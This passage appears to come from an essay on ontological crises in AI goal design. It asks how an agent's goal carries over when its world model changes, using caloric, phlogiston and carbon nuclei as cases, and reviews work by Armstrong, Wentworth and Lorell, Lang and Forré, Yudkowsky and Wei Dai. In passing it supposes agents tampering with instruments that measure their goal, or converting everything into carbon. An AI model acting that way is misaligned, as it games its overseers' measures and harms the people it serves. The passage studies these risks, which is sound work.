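The theories agree about many everyday processes. For example, both predict that mixing a litre of water at 80 °C with a litre at 20 °C gives a temperature of about 50 °C. If the labels record temperatures and the agent can only mix things or put them in contact, each model simulates the other, at least approximately.

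If the agent can also rub things together, the caloric and kinetic models no longer match, because neither can reproduce what the other predicts for a long run of rubbing. Defenders of caloric could say that friction squeezes the fluid out of a piece of metal, but the metal can hold only a limited amount, so it should stop giving off heat after enough rubbing. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that the heat from boring a cannon seemed inexhaustible, as the kinetic theory would predict.

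A new theory of heat that contradicts the old one hardly matters to an agent that wants to keep a house warm. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and then learn that heat is disordered molecular motion. Warm water is still warm, and the article advises them to go on valuing it. They would have a harder time if they had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fire as the same thing, because the two are different under the new theory.

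An agent with the goal of possessing caloric has a more serious problem, because caloric doesn't exist. Modern physics has at least two possible successors to it. One is the energy inside a body. Another is entropy, roughly a measure of how many arrangements of a body's molecules look the same from outside. Entropy passes through an ideal reversible engine without loss, as caloric was supposed to.

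The choice between these successors affects what an agent should do. Slowly compressing a gas in an insulated cylinder raises its energy without changing its entropy, while letting it expand into an empty container raises its entropy and leaves its energy almost exactly unchanged. An agent that wants "as much caloric as possible" should therefore compress the gas if caloric was energy and let it expand if caloric was entropy.

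The revision also removes a limit on what the agent can achieve. In the old model, it could acquire caloric only by taking it from something else, but in the new one it can create entropy by lighting a fire or turn motion into heat by rubbing things together. If its owner wanted it to collect a fair share of a fixed stock, replacing caloric with either entropy or heat doesn't preserve that goal.

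Chang (2003), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, gives reason to doubt that the programmers could have solved the problem by stating the goal using only the parts of the theory that made it successful. He criticizes philosophers who hold that enough of science survives major changes of theory for us to accept the surviving parts as true. In his view, beliefs about caloric as a material fluid, which scientists later gave up, were central to the theory's successes. Programmers who relied on those successes would probably have included the fluid in the goal.

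### Phlogiston and oxygen

Before the 1780s, most chemists explained burning with phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things released. On this theory, a candle in a closed jar goes out once the air can absorb no more phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's theory reversed the direction of the transfer. Burning things take oxygen from the air, and the candle goes out when too little is left.

A simple dictionary translates much of phlogiston theory into oxygen theory. "Releases phlogiston" becomes "takes up oxygen", and "air full of phlogiston" becomes "air without oxygen". If the labels record only what someone would see, such as a lit candle, a shiny metal or the powder left when the metal burns, each model can match the other in many experiments. The models stop matching when the labels include weight, because metals get heavier when they burn, although they are supposed to lose phlogiston.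 Some chemists responded by proposing that phlogiston has negative weight.

A dictionary that translates phlogiston theory into oxygen theory works for an agent that wants to keep a candle alight, but not for one that wants to fill a flask with phlogiston. Having phlogiston translates to lacking oxygen, so a flask containing a vacuum might count as full, though nobody who asked for phlogiston would have meant that.

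Whether some goals carry over depends on how the programmers explained their terms. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *The Advancement of Science* (1993), argues that a scientific term can refer to something on one occasion and to nothing on another. Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston, called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". The name referred to oxygen when he used it for a gas he had prepared and breathed, but to nothing when he meant air with its phlogiston removed, since air never contained any. An agent told to collect dephlogisticated air could continue with oxygen if its programmers had shown it flasks of the gas, but it would have nothing to collect if they had given it only the definition.

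The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003) calls defences of this kind, including Kitcher's, "Pyrrhic victories". They rely on the current theory to identify which parts of an earlier one were right, so they don't help us predict which parts of the current theory will last. Programmers have the same problem when they write a goal, because they don't have the later theory they would need to work out which of their terms refer.

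In his later book *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), Chang argues that chemists also lost an explanation when they gave up phlogiston. The old theory held that metals resemble one another because they are all rich in phlogiston. Lavoisier treated each metal as a separate element and did not explain the resemblance. More than a century later, physicists explained it by the electrons that move freely through metals.

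An agent told to collect whatever metals have in common would have had something to collect under the phlogiston theory, nothing under Lavoisier's, and something again after the discovery of electrons. If it had deleted the goal while it held Lavoisier's theory, it would not have noticed when the goal became achievable again. A test that compares each model only with the one before it would also fail to detect this.

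### Carbon atoms and carbon nuclei

The diamond-making agent began with a model in which carbon atoms were basic objects with no parts. Nuclear physics contradicts that model, because a carbon atom has a nucleus of six protons and some neutrons, surrounded by electrons. The revision changes little in ordinary chemistry, where carbon forms the same bonds as before.

Suppose the labels record only which elements are present and how their atoms are bonded. The new model then simulates the old one for ordinary chemistry, but the old model doesn't simulate the new one, because nuclei can change. Helium can fuse into carbon inside a star, and carbon-14 eventually decays into nitrogen. With these labels, the revision counts as widening even though it denies one of the old model's basic assumptions.

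The agent can restate its goal in terms of six-proton nuclei, but the revision greatly expands what it can do to achieve that goal. In the old model, the agent could only rearrange a fixed amount of carbon. In the new one, it can make carbon from other elements, so it may decide to convert everything else into carbon. The change from caloric to molecular motion removed a similar limit. The programmers may have relied on such limits without stating them, since they were built into the old model.

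The old goal also leaves unclear whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. The programmers could have described carbon as the sixth element or as the element whose atoms weigh about twelve times as much as hydrogen. In the old model, both descriptions applied to the same atoms. Carbon-14 fits only the first description, because it weighs about fourteen times as much as hydrogen.

Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon makes no practical difference to natural diamonds, which contain almost none. But if it does count, an agent that wants as much diamond as possible has a reason to make diamonds out of air, using neutrons to turn ordinary nitrogen into carbon-14. Half of their carbon would turn back into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The diamonds would be radioactive, so someone who wanted jewellery would not accept them, though someone who needed drill bits might.

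| Revision | Exact simulation | Approximate or restricted simulation | Goal that carries over | Goal that is lost or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant acceleration to Newton's gravity | neither way | both ways, for short falls near the ground | drop a parcel onto a target | make a capsule "fall freely" |
| Caloric to molecular motion | neither way | both ways, for mixing and contact, if labels record temperature | keep a house warm | possess caloric |
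| Phlogiston to oxygen | neither way, if labels include weight | both ways, for the visible results of many experiments | keep a candle alight | fill a flask with phlogiston |
| Basic atoms to nuclei | new simulates old, for chemical labels only | both ways, where no nucleus changes | make diamonds from ordinary carbon | decide whether carbon-14 counts |

### Laudan's argument against retention

Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) argues that caloric and phlogiston were not unusual. It lists successful theories about other things we no longer believe in, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medieval medicine and the ether that was supposed to carry light. Laudan estimates that for every successful past theory whose central terms still refer to something, there are half a dozen whose terms don't. The ratio is his impression, and he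 admits that a proper test would need much more historical work. But his examples are enough to refute the claim that if a theory is successful, later science will keep the things it describes.

He mainly criticizes philosophers who believe that later theories normally keep earlier ones as limiting cases, an idea close to Post's correspondence principle. This requires the new theory to assign a value to every variable in the old one, observable or not, and the values must be nearly the same under suitable conditions. Newton's theory does this for the height and speed of a falling stone, but the kinetic theory can't do it for the quantity of caloric in a kettle, because it has no such variable.

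Approximation therefore helps with only some contradictions. An agent can allow for a slightly wrong acceleration by accepting labels that match approximately. But if the labels record caloric, no tolerance will help, because the new states have no amount of caloric to compare with the old amount.

Laudan also doubts that scientists try to preserve old theories. As far as he knows, nobody criticized the wave theory of light for not keeping the mechanisms of the particle theory. He thinks scientists accept a theory that works, whether or not it keeps its predecessor's laws and mechanisms. If he is right, an agent that required every new theory to keep all of the old one's laws and mechanisms would have rejected much of what human scientists have learned.

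Some of Laudan's opponents claim only that new theories in mature sciences keep the old ones as limiting cases. Laudan replies that they usually define a mature science as one where this happens, which makes the claim true by definition. Restricting the claim to mature sciences would not help an agent much anyway, because its programmers may have to state its goal before they have a mature theory.

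### Worrall's reply and goals about objects

John Worrall answered Laudan in 1989 with a view known as structural realism. His example is the change from Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as a vibration in an elastic solid ether to James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes, Worrall says that the "form or structure" of Fresnel's theory survived, which is more than its successful predictions but less than the full theory.

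Fresnel's equations for reflection passed into Maxwell's theory unchanged. When light in air strikes a transparent surface head-on, for example, the fraction that it reflects is

((n − 1)/(n + 1))²,

where n is the refractive index of the material. For glass with n = 1.5, this is 4% in both theories. An agent told to keep the glare from a window below 5% could therefore change theories without any difficulty. Its goal concerns a quantity that the equation describes, and it doesn't matter what the light is made of.

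Worrall accepts that old equations rarely carry over intact like this, and more often reappear only as limiting cases of new ones. A limiting case would still be enough for many practical goals, as it was for the falling parcel.

But an equation can survive without its subject. A weight on a spring and an electric charge in a circuit with a coil and a capacitor both obey

a·x″ + b·x′ + c·x = 0,

where a, b and c are constants, x′ is the rate at which x changes and x″ is the rate at which x′ changes. For the spring, x is the weight's distance from rest. For the circuit, it is the charge on the capacitor. With the right constants, the two systems behave identically apart from what x stands for. Yet nobody who asked an agent to keep a weight swinging would be satisfied with a charge that moved back and forth instead.

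Stemeroff (2022) raises a related difficulty for structural realism. The retained structure has to be evidence that the two theories accurately represent the same reality. Otherwise, a critic can say that scientists kept the equations only because they were convenient. An agent needs this evidence too, because it can't tell from shared equations alone whether the new model describes what it was supposed to care about.

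A goal about an object can fail to carry over even when two theories clearly describe the same phenomena. Maxwell believed in the ether, and physicists later gave it up but kept his equations. Suppose an agent's goal was to bring a laboratory to rest relative to the ether. After the change, the agent could still predict light and radio waves with the same equations, but its new model would contain no ether for the goal to refer to.

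## Requiring a translation of states or concepts instead of matching behaviour

The ether and falling parcel cases show that matching predictions are neither enough for a goal to carry over nor always necessary. This suggests requiring a translation instead of matching behaviour, meaning a map between the states or concepts of the two models. De Blanc's φ is such a map, but he selects it by how well it lets each model predict the other. Other proposals require a map but let the new model disagree with the old one about at least some of what happens.

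### Refinement, refactoring and splintering

In his 2020 formalism, Armstrong writes a model as a triple M = (F, E, Q) of features, environments and probabilities. An environment is a combination of feature values, such as a room's temperature and pressure. A new model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) refines M if a map q takes some part of E*, written E*₀, onto the whole of E, and the probabilities

Q*₀(A | B) = Q*(q⁻¹(A) | q⁻¹(B))

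are at least as good as Q(A | B). A and B are sets of old environments, and q⁻¹(A) is the set of new environments that q sends into A. Armstrong leaves "at least as good" open, but he has accuracy and simplicity in mind.

His main illustration is the ideal gas law, which is the same for all gases. Van der Waals's more accurate equation also includes the space that molecules occupy, which differs from one gas to another. A litre of gas at a given pressure and temperature is therefore one environment in the old model but several in the new one, such as a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen. The map q does not depend on which gas it is.

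Under this definition, every old environment (E) needs a counterpart in the new model, but the probabilities (Q) can change in any way that doesn't make them worse, so a refinement can contradict the old model. Suppose an environment is a height and the time a stone takes to fall from it. Galileo's theory and Newton's can both describe any such pair, and they disagree only about which time goes with which height. If q leaves every pair unchanged, Newton's theory refines Galileo's, even though neither simulates the other exactly.

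A reward function R on the old environments carries over by

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

Armstrong calls R* a refactoring of R. He pulls the function back as de Blanc does with a utility function, except that q may be defined on only part of the new model. For the widening door, q can map open to open and stuck to stuck, which fixes their scores at 1 and 0. A broken door lies outside E*₀, so R* is a refactoring whatever score it gives that state.

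To choose among these, Armstrong looks for a natural refactoring, one that is simple to state in terms of the new features. If there is exactly one, the goal carries over. Otherwise the refinement splinters the reward function. The less technical *Reward splintering for AI design* explains that most descriptive labels, such as "happiness", stand for collections of correlated features. When the features are no longer correlated, the label applies less well, and a reward defined on it splinters. Armstrong's slides for *“Generalised” models* include the concepts of Aristotelian, Newtonian, relativistic and quantum physics among their examples of splintering in physics.

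Armstrong adapts Yudkowsky's example of a factory that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. Suppose the old model records only colour, and the reward is the number of red objects. The new model also records shape. As long as every red object is a cube and every cube is red, the agent can count red objects or cubes, or take any weighted average of the two, and get the same answer. If the new model also allows blue cubes, counting red objects and counting cubes are both natural refactorings of the reward but give different answers, so the reward has splintered.

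Much depends here on what counts as "natural". A reward that counts every red object except one particular object the old model didn't cover would also agree with the old reward wherever the old reward applied. Without some standard of simplicity, a reward function would splinter whenever the new model contained anything new. The designer has to supply that standard, as with the preference for smooth utility functions on the longer line.

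Armstrong points out that natural refactorings, unlike simulations, do not always combine over a series of revisions. Suppose an agent learned its goal in a room where all the red objects were cubes, using a model that records only colour. It then extends that model to a warehouse where colour and shape vary separately, and the natural extension of its goal is to count red objects there. When it later starts recording shape as well, counting red objects is still natural because its goal in the warehouse was already about colour. But if it had gone directly from the first model to the last, it would have had to choose between counting red objects and counting cubes. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the one from the original training environment.

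The definition of refinement also doesn't determine what the old environments correspond to. The contradicting door has two outcomes, stuck and broken. A map that sends stuck to stuck and broken to open covers both old outcomes, so only comparing probabilities could rule it out. This map would give the agent a utility of 1 for breaking the door. Designers could require q to respect the labels, but would then need labels that mean the same thing in both models, which a simulation test also needs.

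### Two models as views of a third

Armstrong later replaced the map q with a relation, which can link one old environment to several new ones and the reverse. In *Generalised models as a category*, he calls the triple (F, E, Q) a generalised model. A relation r between the environments of M₀ and M₁ is a morphism if, for every set A of old environments and every set B of new ones,

Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) and Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B)).

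Here r(A) contains every new environment that r links to something in A, and r⁻¹(B) contains every old environment that r links to something in B. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the links. All the probability that flows out of A has to arrive in r(A), which may also receive probability from old environments outside A.

Suppose the old model gives "stuck" a probability of 0.4, and the new one splits this into 0.3 for rust and 0.1 for a bolt. If r links "stuck" to both causes and "open" to "open", both inequalities hold for every choice of A and B.

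Armstrong proves that every morphism has an underlying model, which has the features of both the old and new models. Each of its environments is a pair of linked environments, one old and one new. An old environment's probability in the old model is the sum of the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it, and the same is true of new environments in the new model. The old and new models are therefore both partial views of the underlying model. For the door with rust and a bolt, the underlying model is the table of weights used to define probabilistic simulation.

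The existence of an underlying model doesn't always determine how to carry a goal over, because the same relation may have several. Suppose the old outcomes are open and stuck, the new ones are X and Y, all four have probability ½, and r links both old outcomes to both new ones. One underlying model always pairs open with X, and another always pairs open with Y. If open has a utility of 1 and stuck has a utility of 0, then X should have a utility of 1 under the first model and 0 under the second.

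If r links "broken" to nothing in the old model, the second inequality forces the probability of "broken" to be zero. Similarly, an old outcome with no link must already have had a probability of zero. An agent therefore can't add or remove a possibility with positive probability unless it treats that possibility as a version of something in the other model.

Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, relaxes these conditions because real revisions usually change some probabilities. He requires only that r link each environment with positive probability to at least one environment with positive probability in the other model. L(r) is the smallest total change to the two models' probabilities that would make r a proper morphism. For any α from 0 to 1, there is an underlying model whose probabilities differ from the old model's by α · L(r) and from the new model's by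 (1 − α) · L(r). Setting α = 0 treats the old model as correct, and setting α = 1 does the same for the new one.

Armstrong suggests that L(r) could measure how severe an ontological crisis is. L(r) is low if the two models make similar predictions or differ only in unlikely situations. He notes that it does not depend on how much the features themselves have changed.

L(r) also doesn't depend on what the agent values. Suppose the old model gives "open" a probability of 0.6 and "stuck" 0.4, and the new one gives "open" 0.5, "stuck" 0.4 and "broken" 0.1. If r links "broken" to "stuck", L(r) is 0.2, because 0.1 has to move from one outcome to another. If r links "broken" to "open", L(r) is zero, because 0.5 and 0.1 happen to add up to 0.6. A designer who chose the relation with the lowest L(r) would count a broken door as an open one. This isn't a fault in Armstrong's measure, because he takes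 r as given, but the designer still has to decide what a broken door is worth.

### A wider model that allows for both

A third model can also be more permissive than the two it connects. Neither the old door model nor the contradicting one simulates the other, but the widening model, in which a push can leave the door open, stuck or broken, simulates both. An agent can therefore make the contradicting revision in two steps, first widening its model by adding "broken" and then narrowing it by removing "open".

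Logicians describe similar steps in the theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed in the 1980s. An expansion adds a belief, which rules out possibilities, and a contraction gives up a belief, which allows more of them. To accept something that contradicts their beliefs, people first give up enough of those beliefs to remove the contradiction and then add the new one. This rule is called the Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi. In the door example, the agent gives up the belief that a push never breaks the door and then adds the belief that a push never opens it.

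If the old model allowed only "open" as the result of a push and the new one allowed only "broken", an agent that narrowed first would be left with no possible result for the push. Widening first avoids this. It also keeps the score for "open" available while the agent decides on a score for "broken", so the agent can compare the two.

Only the widening step is difficult for the goal, because the agent has to choose U(broken). The narrowing step requires no further choices, because every remaining state already has a score.

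The comparison with belief revision is limited because the standard theory uses one language throughout. A person who doesn't believe the door can break can still express the idea that it can. An agent that moves from classical to quantum physics, however, has to add new concepts as well as new possibilities.

One might hope to turn this into a requirement, under which an agent may adopt a new model only if some third model simulates both it and the old one. However, such a model always exists:

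1. Take any two transition systems, M and N, and treat them as a single system with all the states, starting states and steps of both.
2. Pair each state of M with itself in the combined system. It has the same label there and can take the same steps, so the combined system simulates M.
3. Do the same for N.

For classical and quantum physics, the combined system describes a world that is either classical throughout or quantum throughout. An agent unsure which theory was true might believe exactly this. Only the classical states have scores, and nothing connects them to the quantum states.

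So the requirement excludes nothing. This also means that an agent can't safely accept a revision whenever either model simulates the other, because it could then get from any model to any other in two steps, by widening to the combined system and then narrowing.

To be useful, a requirement of this kind has to limit the third model. Designers could insist that the goal gives a score to every state in it, which excludes the combined system of classical and quantum physics unless someone first decides how to score the quantum states. Some pairs of theories have a third model that meets this condition easily. Consider the family of laws

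g(h) = g₀ · (R / (R + h))ⁿ.

This gives Galileo's constant acceleration when n = 0 and Newton's law when n = 2. A model that leaves n open simulates both theories. Every state in it has a height and a speed, so a goal about dropping a parcel onto a target applies whatever the value of n. But someone would have to think of this family of laws, and there is no equally obvious family that covers both caloric and molecular motion and contains a quantity called caloric.

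### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition for whether a goal will carry over that designers could check before they have seen the new model, because it applies mainly to the concept the goal is about. The paper is about latent variables, which a model uses to explain its observations but which are not themselves observed. The temperature of a gas and the bias of a coin can both be latent variables.

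Let X₁ and X₂ be two observable parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable in the old model. Wentworth and Lorell define two properties:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Λ explains everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent variable with both properties is called natural. The standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a container. Measuring any moderately large portion of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no information about the state of another portion some distance away, so temperature also mediates between them.

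Suppose a new model gives X₁ and X₂ the same joint probabilities as the old one but explains them with a different latent variable, Λ′. Suppose also that Λ and Λ′ both mediate between X₁ and X₂. The theorem is that Λ is a function of every such Λ′ if and only if Λ is natural.

Suppose the conditions hold exactly, and assume first that Λ is natural. For any fixed value of Λ′, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of Λ′ therefore determines a single value of Λ.

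For the other direction, assume the guarantee holds. The new model could use X₁ as its latent variable, because conditioning on X₁ makes it constant and therefore independent of X₂. The guarantee then implies that X₁ determines Λ. The new model could also use X₂, so X₂ determines Λ too. Λ is therefore redundant, and since it mediates by assumption, it is natural.

The function in the theorem maps values of the new variable to values of the old one, which is the direction an agent needs to pull back a utility function. The agent can calculate the function at any value of Λ′ by taking some X₁ that is possible under the new model given that value and applying f₁ to it.

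This partly answers Stanford's complaint that people can identify the lasting parts of a theory only after they have its successor. Programmers could use the old model alone to check whether a concept is natural. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could also use the condition to check that their work is likely to carry over into theories nobody has thought of yet.

In practice, the conditions hold only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. She starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. The majority side in the second batch is nearly always the majority side in the first, so seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority.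 The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

These figures are averages, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, where it approaches one bit. This is unlikely to matter to someone who meets coins at random, but an agent that makes its own coins could make many that are nearly fair. The old concept of "the side that usually wins" would then be unreliable for most of the coins the agent met.

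Some goals also concern things that leave only one trace. If someone wants a particular letter to stay in a locked drawer, there may be no evidence outside the drawer of whether it is there. The concept is then not redundant between the drawer and the rest of the room, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a new model will preserve it.

The theorem requires both models to assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, which is a more serious limit for contradicting revisions. Suppose a camera and a sensor on the hinge both detect whether a door is open. In the old model, "open" can be a natural latent variable between their readings. The contradicting model gives an "open" reading zero probability after a push, so the two models' probabilities differ and the theorem doesn't apply.

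The two models don't have to agree about everything, so designers can look for observations on which they do. For Galileo's and Newton's theories, these could be rough measurements of short falls. But the guarantee then covers the concept only as it appears in those measurements, and the goal may concern falls from much greater heights. Post's principle has the same difficulty with goals outside the confirmed domain.

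The models also need to describe the observations in the same terms. If X₁ and X₂ are the positions and velocities of classical atoms in two portions of gas, a quantum model has no variables that match them exactly. Thermometer readings would be easier to describe in both models, but a goal defined through instruments gives the agent a reason to tamper with the instruments.

Finally, the theorem carries over a variable's values but not the theory behind it. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are records of a stone's mass and velocity at two moments as it drifts through empty space. Either record is enough to calculate the stone's impetus, which is mass times velocity, so Newtonian mechanics must determine the same number. An agent that wanted to increase impetus would therefore end up increasing momentum, though Feyerabend denied that impetus and momentum are the same thing.

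### Covering a person's features with richer ones

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, require a translation between two sets of features. They address the problem that people who give feedback on an AI system may misunderstand what it did. If designers know what a person believed had happened, they can interpret the feedback as a judgment of that instead of what really happened.

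Their model of a person has four parts:

- a set of features, Ω;
- a function λ, which gives the true strength of each feature in a trajectory ξ (a complete sequence of states and actions);
- a function ε, which gives the strength the person believes each feature has after seeing an observation o;
- a set V of reward vectors that the person might have, each with one number per feature.

If R is the person's reward vector, the true value of a trajectory and the person's feedback on an observation are

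G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) · R(ω) and G_O(o) = Σ ε(o)(ω) · R(ω),

where both sums run over all the features ω in Ω. Lang and Forré call the model complete if every reward vector in V that fits the feedback gives the same values to all trajectories. The feedback then determines what the person wants, even if the person sometimes misjudges what happened.

In one example, someone rates pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If the person notices no flaws in the other pieces, the feedback is compatible with a reward for security flaws. Adding a piece whose flaw the person notices removes the ambiguity, even though the person still misjudges the piece with the missed flaw.

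Designers don't know exactly which features a person uses, so they may have to work with a richer model, M̂, than the person's own, M. M̂ covers M if, for every reward vector in M, some reward vector in M̂ gives the same value to every trajectory and the same feedback on every observation. If M̂ covers M, then by the paper's Theorem 3.2 it can represent the person's true values and feedback, and it leaves at least as much ambiguity as M. If M̂ is also complete, every reward vector in M̂ that fits the feedback gives the person's true values.

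Theorem 3.5 connects covering with translation. M̂ covers M exactly when a linear map takes the reward vectors of M to reward vectors of M̂ without changing any values or feedback. A sufficient condition is a linear translation Ψ from the richer features to the person's features, such that

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) and Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o)

for every trajectory and every observation. If V includes all possible reward vectors, this condition is also necessary.

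A variant of the door example illustrates the theorems. Suppose the person cares only about whether the doorway is passable, and the richer model records both whether the door has swung open and whether it has come off its hinges.

| Result | Swung open | Off its hinges | Passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Broken | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The translation is Ψ(a, b) = a + b. If the person also judges each result correctly, Ψ translates their beliefs too, so the richer model covers the person's model. A reward of 1 for "passable" becomes a reward of 1 for each of the two features in the richer model.

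Suppose the person gives feedback on an open door and a stuck one but never sees a broken one. In the person's own model, this feedback determines the reward for "passable", so the model is complete. In the richer model, it determines the reward for "swung open" but not the reward for "off its hinges", so the richer model has more ambiguity, as Theorem 3.2 allows. If the person also sees a broken door and recognizes that it is passable, the feedback determines both rewards.

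Requiring covering excludes some successors, whereas requiring only that a third model exist does not. If the richer model recorded only whether the door had swung open, stuck and broken doors would have the same features, so no translation could make one passable and the other not.

Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a capable AI model as the richer features. Other researchers have found linear maps from such representations to features that people can interpret, which gives some reason to expect that a translation exists. The designers would not need to know the translation, as long as it existed and the richer model was complete.

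But Lang and Forré give both models the same environment, with its states, actions and transition probabilities fixed at the start. The models differ only in their features, beliefs and possible rewards. The person's λ has to give every feature a strength in every possible trajectory, including those the person has never imagined. In the door example, the table already lists a broken door as passable. During an ontological crisis, the agent may have no such entry to translate, because the old concept never covered that case.

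When the old concept does have definite implications, a translation test can at least detect that nothing in the new model fits them. In caloric theory, an insulated gas keeps the same amount of caloric however its volume changes. Suppose the new model's features are energy and entropy, and caloric is translated as a · energy + b · entropy. Slow compression changes only the energy, so a must be zero. Free expansion changes almost only the entropy, so b must also be zero. The only translation left assigns zero caloric to every gas, so an agent that wanted as much caloric as possible would have no preference among gases.

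## Requiring no relation between the models and re-deciding what the goal refers to

Designers could let the agent adopt whichever model the evidence best supports, with no required relation to the old one, and have someone decide separately what the goal refers to in the new model. An agent that wanted caloric could then accept the kinetic theory even if no translation preserves what caloric was supposed to do. Making the agent reject the theory would make it predict badly, because the theory is right. The evidence that heat is molecular motion can't show by itself whether someone who wanted caloric should now want energy, entropy or nothing, because that is partly a question about what is worth wanting.

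Requiring no relation between the models lets the agent learn as freely as scientists do and avoids the problem AIXI-atomic ran into. All the difficulty is then in deciding what the goal refers to in the new model, so the approach depends heavily on whether there are good rules for doing that.

### Rescuing and rewinding

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default value Y as they valued X. He means this as advice, not as a prediction of what people will do.

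Yudkowsky considers people who value warmth, learn some physics and conclude that there is really no such thing as heat. But physics has shown only that heat is not basic. To conclude that nothing in the world deserves their old feelings about warmth, they must also assume that only basic things can have value. Yudkowsky finds this assumption about values strange, since nobody had any reason to expect the lowest level of physics to match the concepts people are born with. Similarly, people who learned that the sun doesn't circle the earth didn't conclude that there was no sun.

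The default works well for the diamond-making agent, because carbon atoms do consist of nuclei and electrons. It doesn't help with caloric, which doesn't consist of anything. Yudkowsky imagines someone who liked warmth, came to believe that a fluid caused it, and then decided that the fluid was what made warmth good. When the fluid turns out not to exist, this person can respond in three ways:

- Give up, and stop caring about warmth altogether.
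- Find the nearest substitute, which means valuing whatever in the new physics most resembles the fluid. (Yudkowsky suggests electricity, without much conviction.)
- Rewind, which means dropping the theory about the fluid, going back to the liking for warmth that came before it, and attaching that to molecular motion.

The same choices face someone who believes that "good" means "commanded by God" and then stops believing in God. They can despair, look for the closest thing to a God, or return to the moral feelings they had before they adopted the theory.

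Yudkowsky finds rewinding the most appealing response in both cases, but he admits that each of the three is internally consistent. An agent that had fully settled on one would not want to switch to another. If it had erased its interest in warmth, for example, it would not want that interest back. He therefore addresses people who are still confused, and appeals to their intuition that ending up valuing nothing would not be sensible. He also suggests imagining that you had always known the truth and that nobody had ever told you to find it upsetting. Someone who grew up knowing that heat is molecular motion would probably just like warm rooms.

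An artificial agent may find it harder than a person to go back to the attitude behind its goal. A person's liking for warmth is older than any theory of heat, but an agent whose programmers gave it a utility function that counts caloric has no such earlier attitude. It would need a record of why the programmers wanted caloric, or a way to ask them. Yudkowsky describes aliens in a similar position, who are born feeling that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands define what is right. If they begin to doubt that she is all-knowing, they could accept commands from a queen who merely knows a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. He thinks they would more likely ask the Hive Queen what to do.

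It is also unclear how far back an agent should go in its reasoning when it re-decides what its goal refers to. Yudkowsky's character Alice believes in private property and is troubled to learn that her possessions and her body are made of atoms that mix with everyone else's. Her belief never depended on a mistake about physics, so she could apply it to collections of atoms. Or she could start again from her feelings about ownership and reward, and might then reach a different view.

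Yudkowsky leaves open which explicit moral theories to keep. Discarding them all could lose some of the best parts of ethics. The conviction that slavery is wrong, for example, came partly from the belief that God created all souls equal, which he considers a factual mistake. But keeping every theory could preserve much that is incoherent or cruel. One option is to have someone look at the results of each rule and reject any that horrify them. However, he notes that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little later people value a glorious death in battle.

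### How people manage

If people had a reliable procedure for re-deciding what their goals refer to, designers could try to copy it. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, doubts that they have one. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, with a world model of everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The utility function no longer receives the list of objects it needs as input, so it produces an error and the robot crashes.

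People can still function after learning particle physics, but Wei Dai thinks this is because they never really switch models. They still divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and use physics only for particular problems. This cleverly spares them from working out which movements of particles constitute pain. He doubts that this approach will work in a future where people might have a huge number of copies, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. Someone would then have to say what "myself" and "another person" refer to.

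He also disagrees with the wiki entry by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, which uses loss of faith as its example of a human crisis. A world of people and matter is the believer's world with the number of gods set to zero, so the revision seems mild to him compared with a change to microscopic particles. It narrows the believer's model but leaves most of their other concepts intact.

One commenter replies that everyday preferences already apply to the physical world. Some process leads from the physical world to a person's picture of it, and another leads from the picture to a judgement of how good things are. Together they assign a value to every physical state that produces a picture. This amounts to de Blanc's U(φ(x)) with perception as the map φ. The advantage is that the agent already has this map, but the map includes every error of perception. If somebody warms the thermometer in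 a cold room, the agent's picture shows a warm room, and the physical state gets a high score.

Wei Dai raises the possibility that no acceptable translation exists. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, and human world models evolved so haphazardly that there may be no principled way to carry human values over to a new model. Another commenter thinks the problem is that too many translations exist. If the only requirement is that the robot still collects change in the kind of house it was built for, a huge number of new utility functions will do. These views are compatible, because many translations could fit the old cases with no principled reason to prefer any one of them.

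A third commenter observes that it is much harder to deal with something that turns out not to be real than with something that turns out not to be basic. Yudkowsky's default also stops working at roughly this point. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) objects that most published examples have a fairly obvious resolution, and tries to describe one its author doesn't know how to resolve.

### Preferences over events

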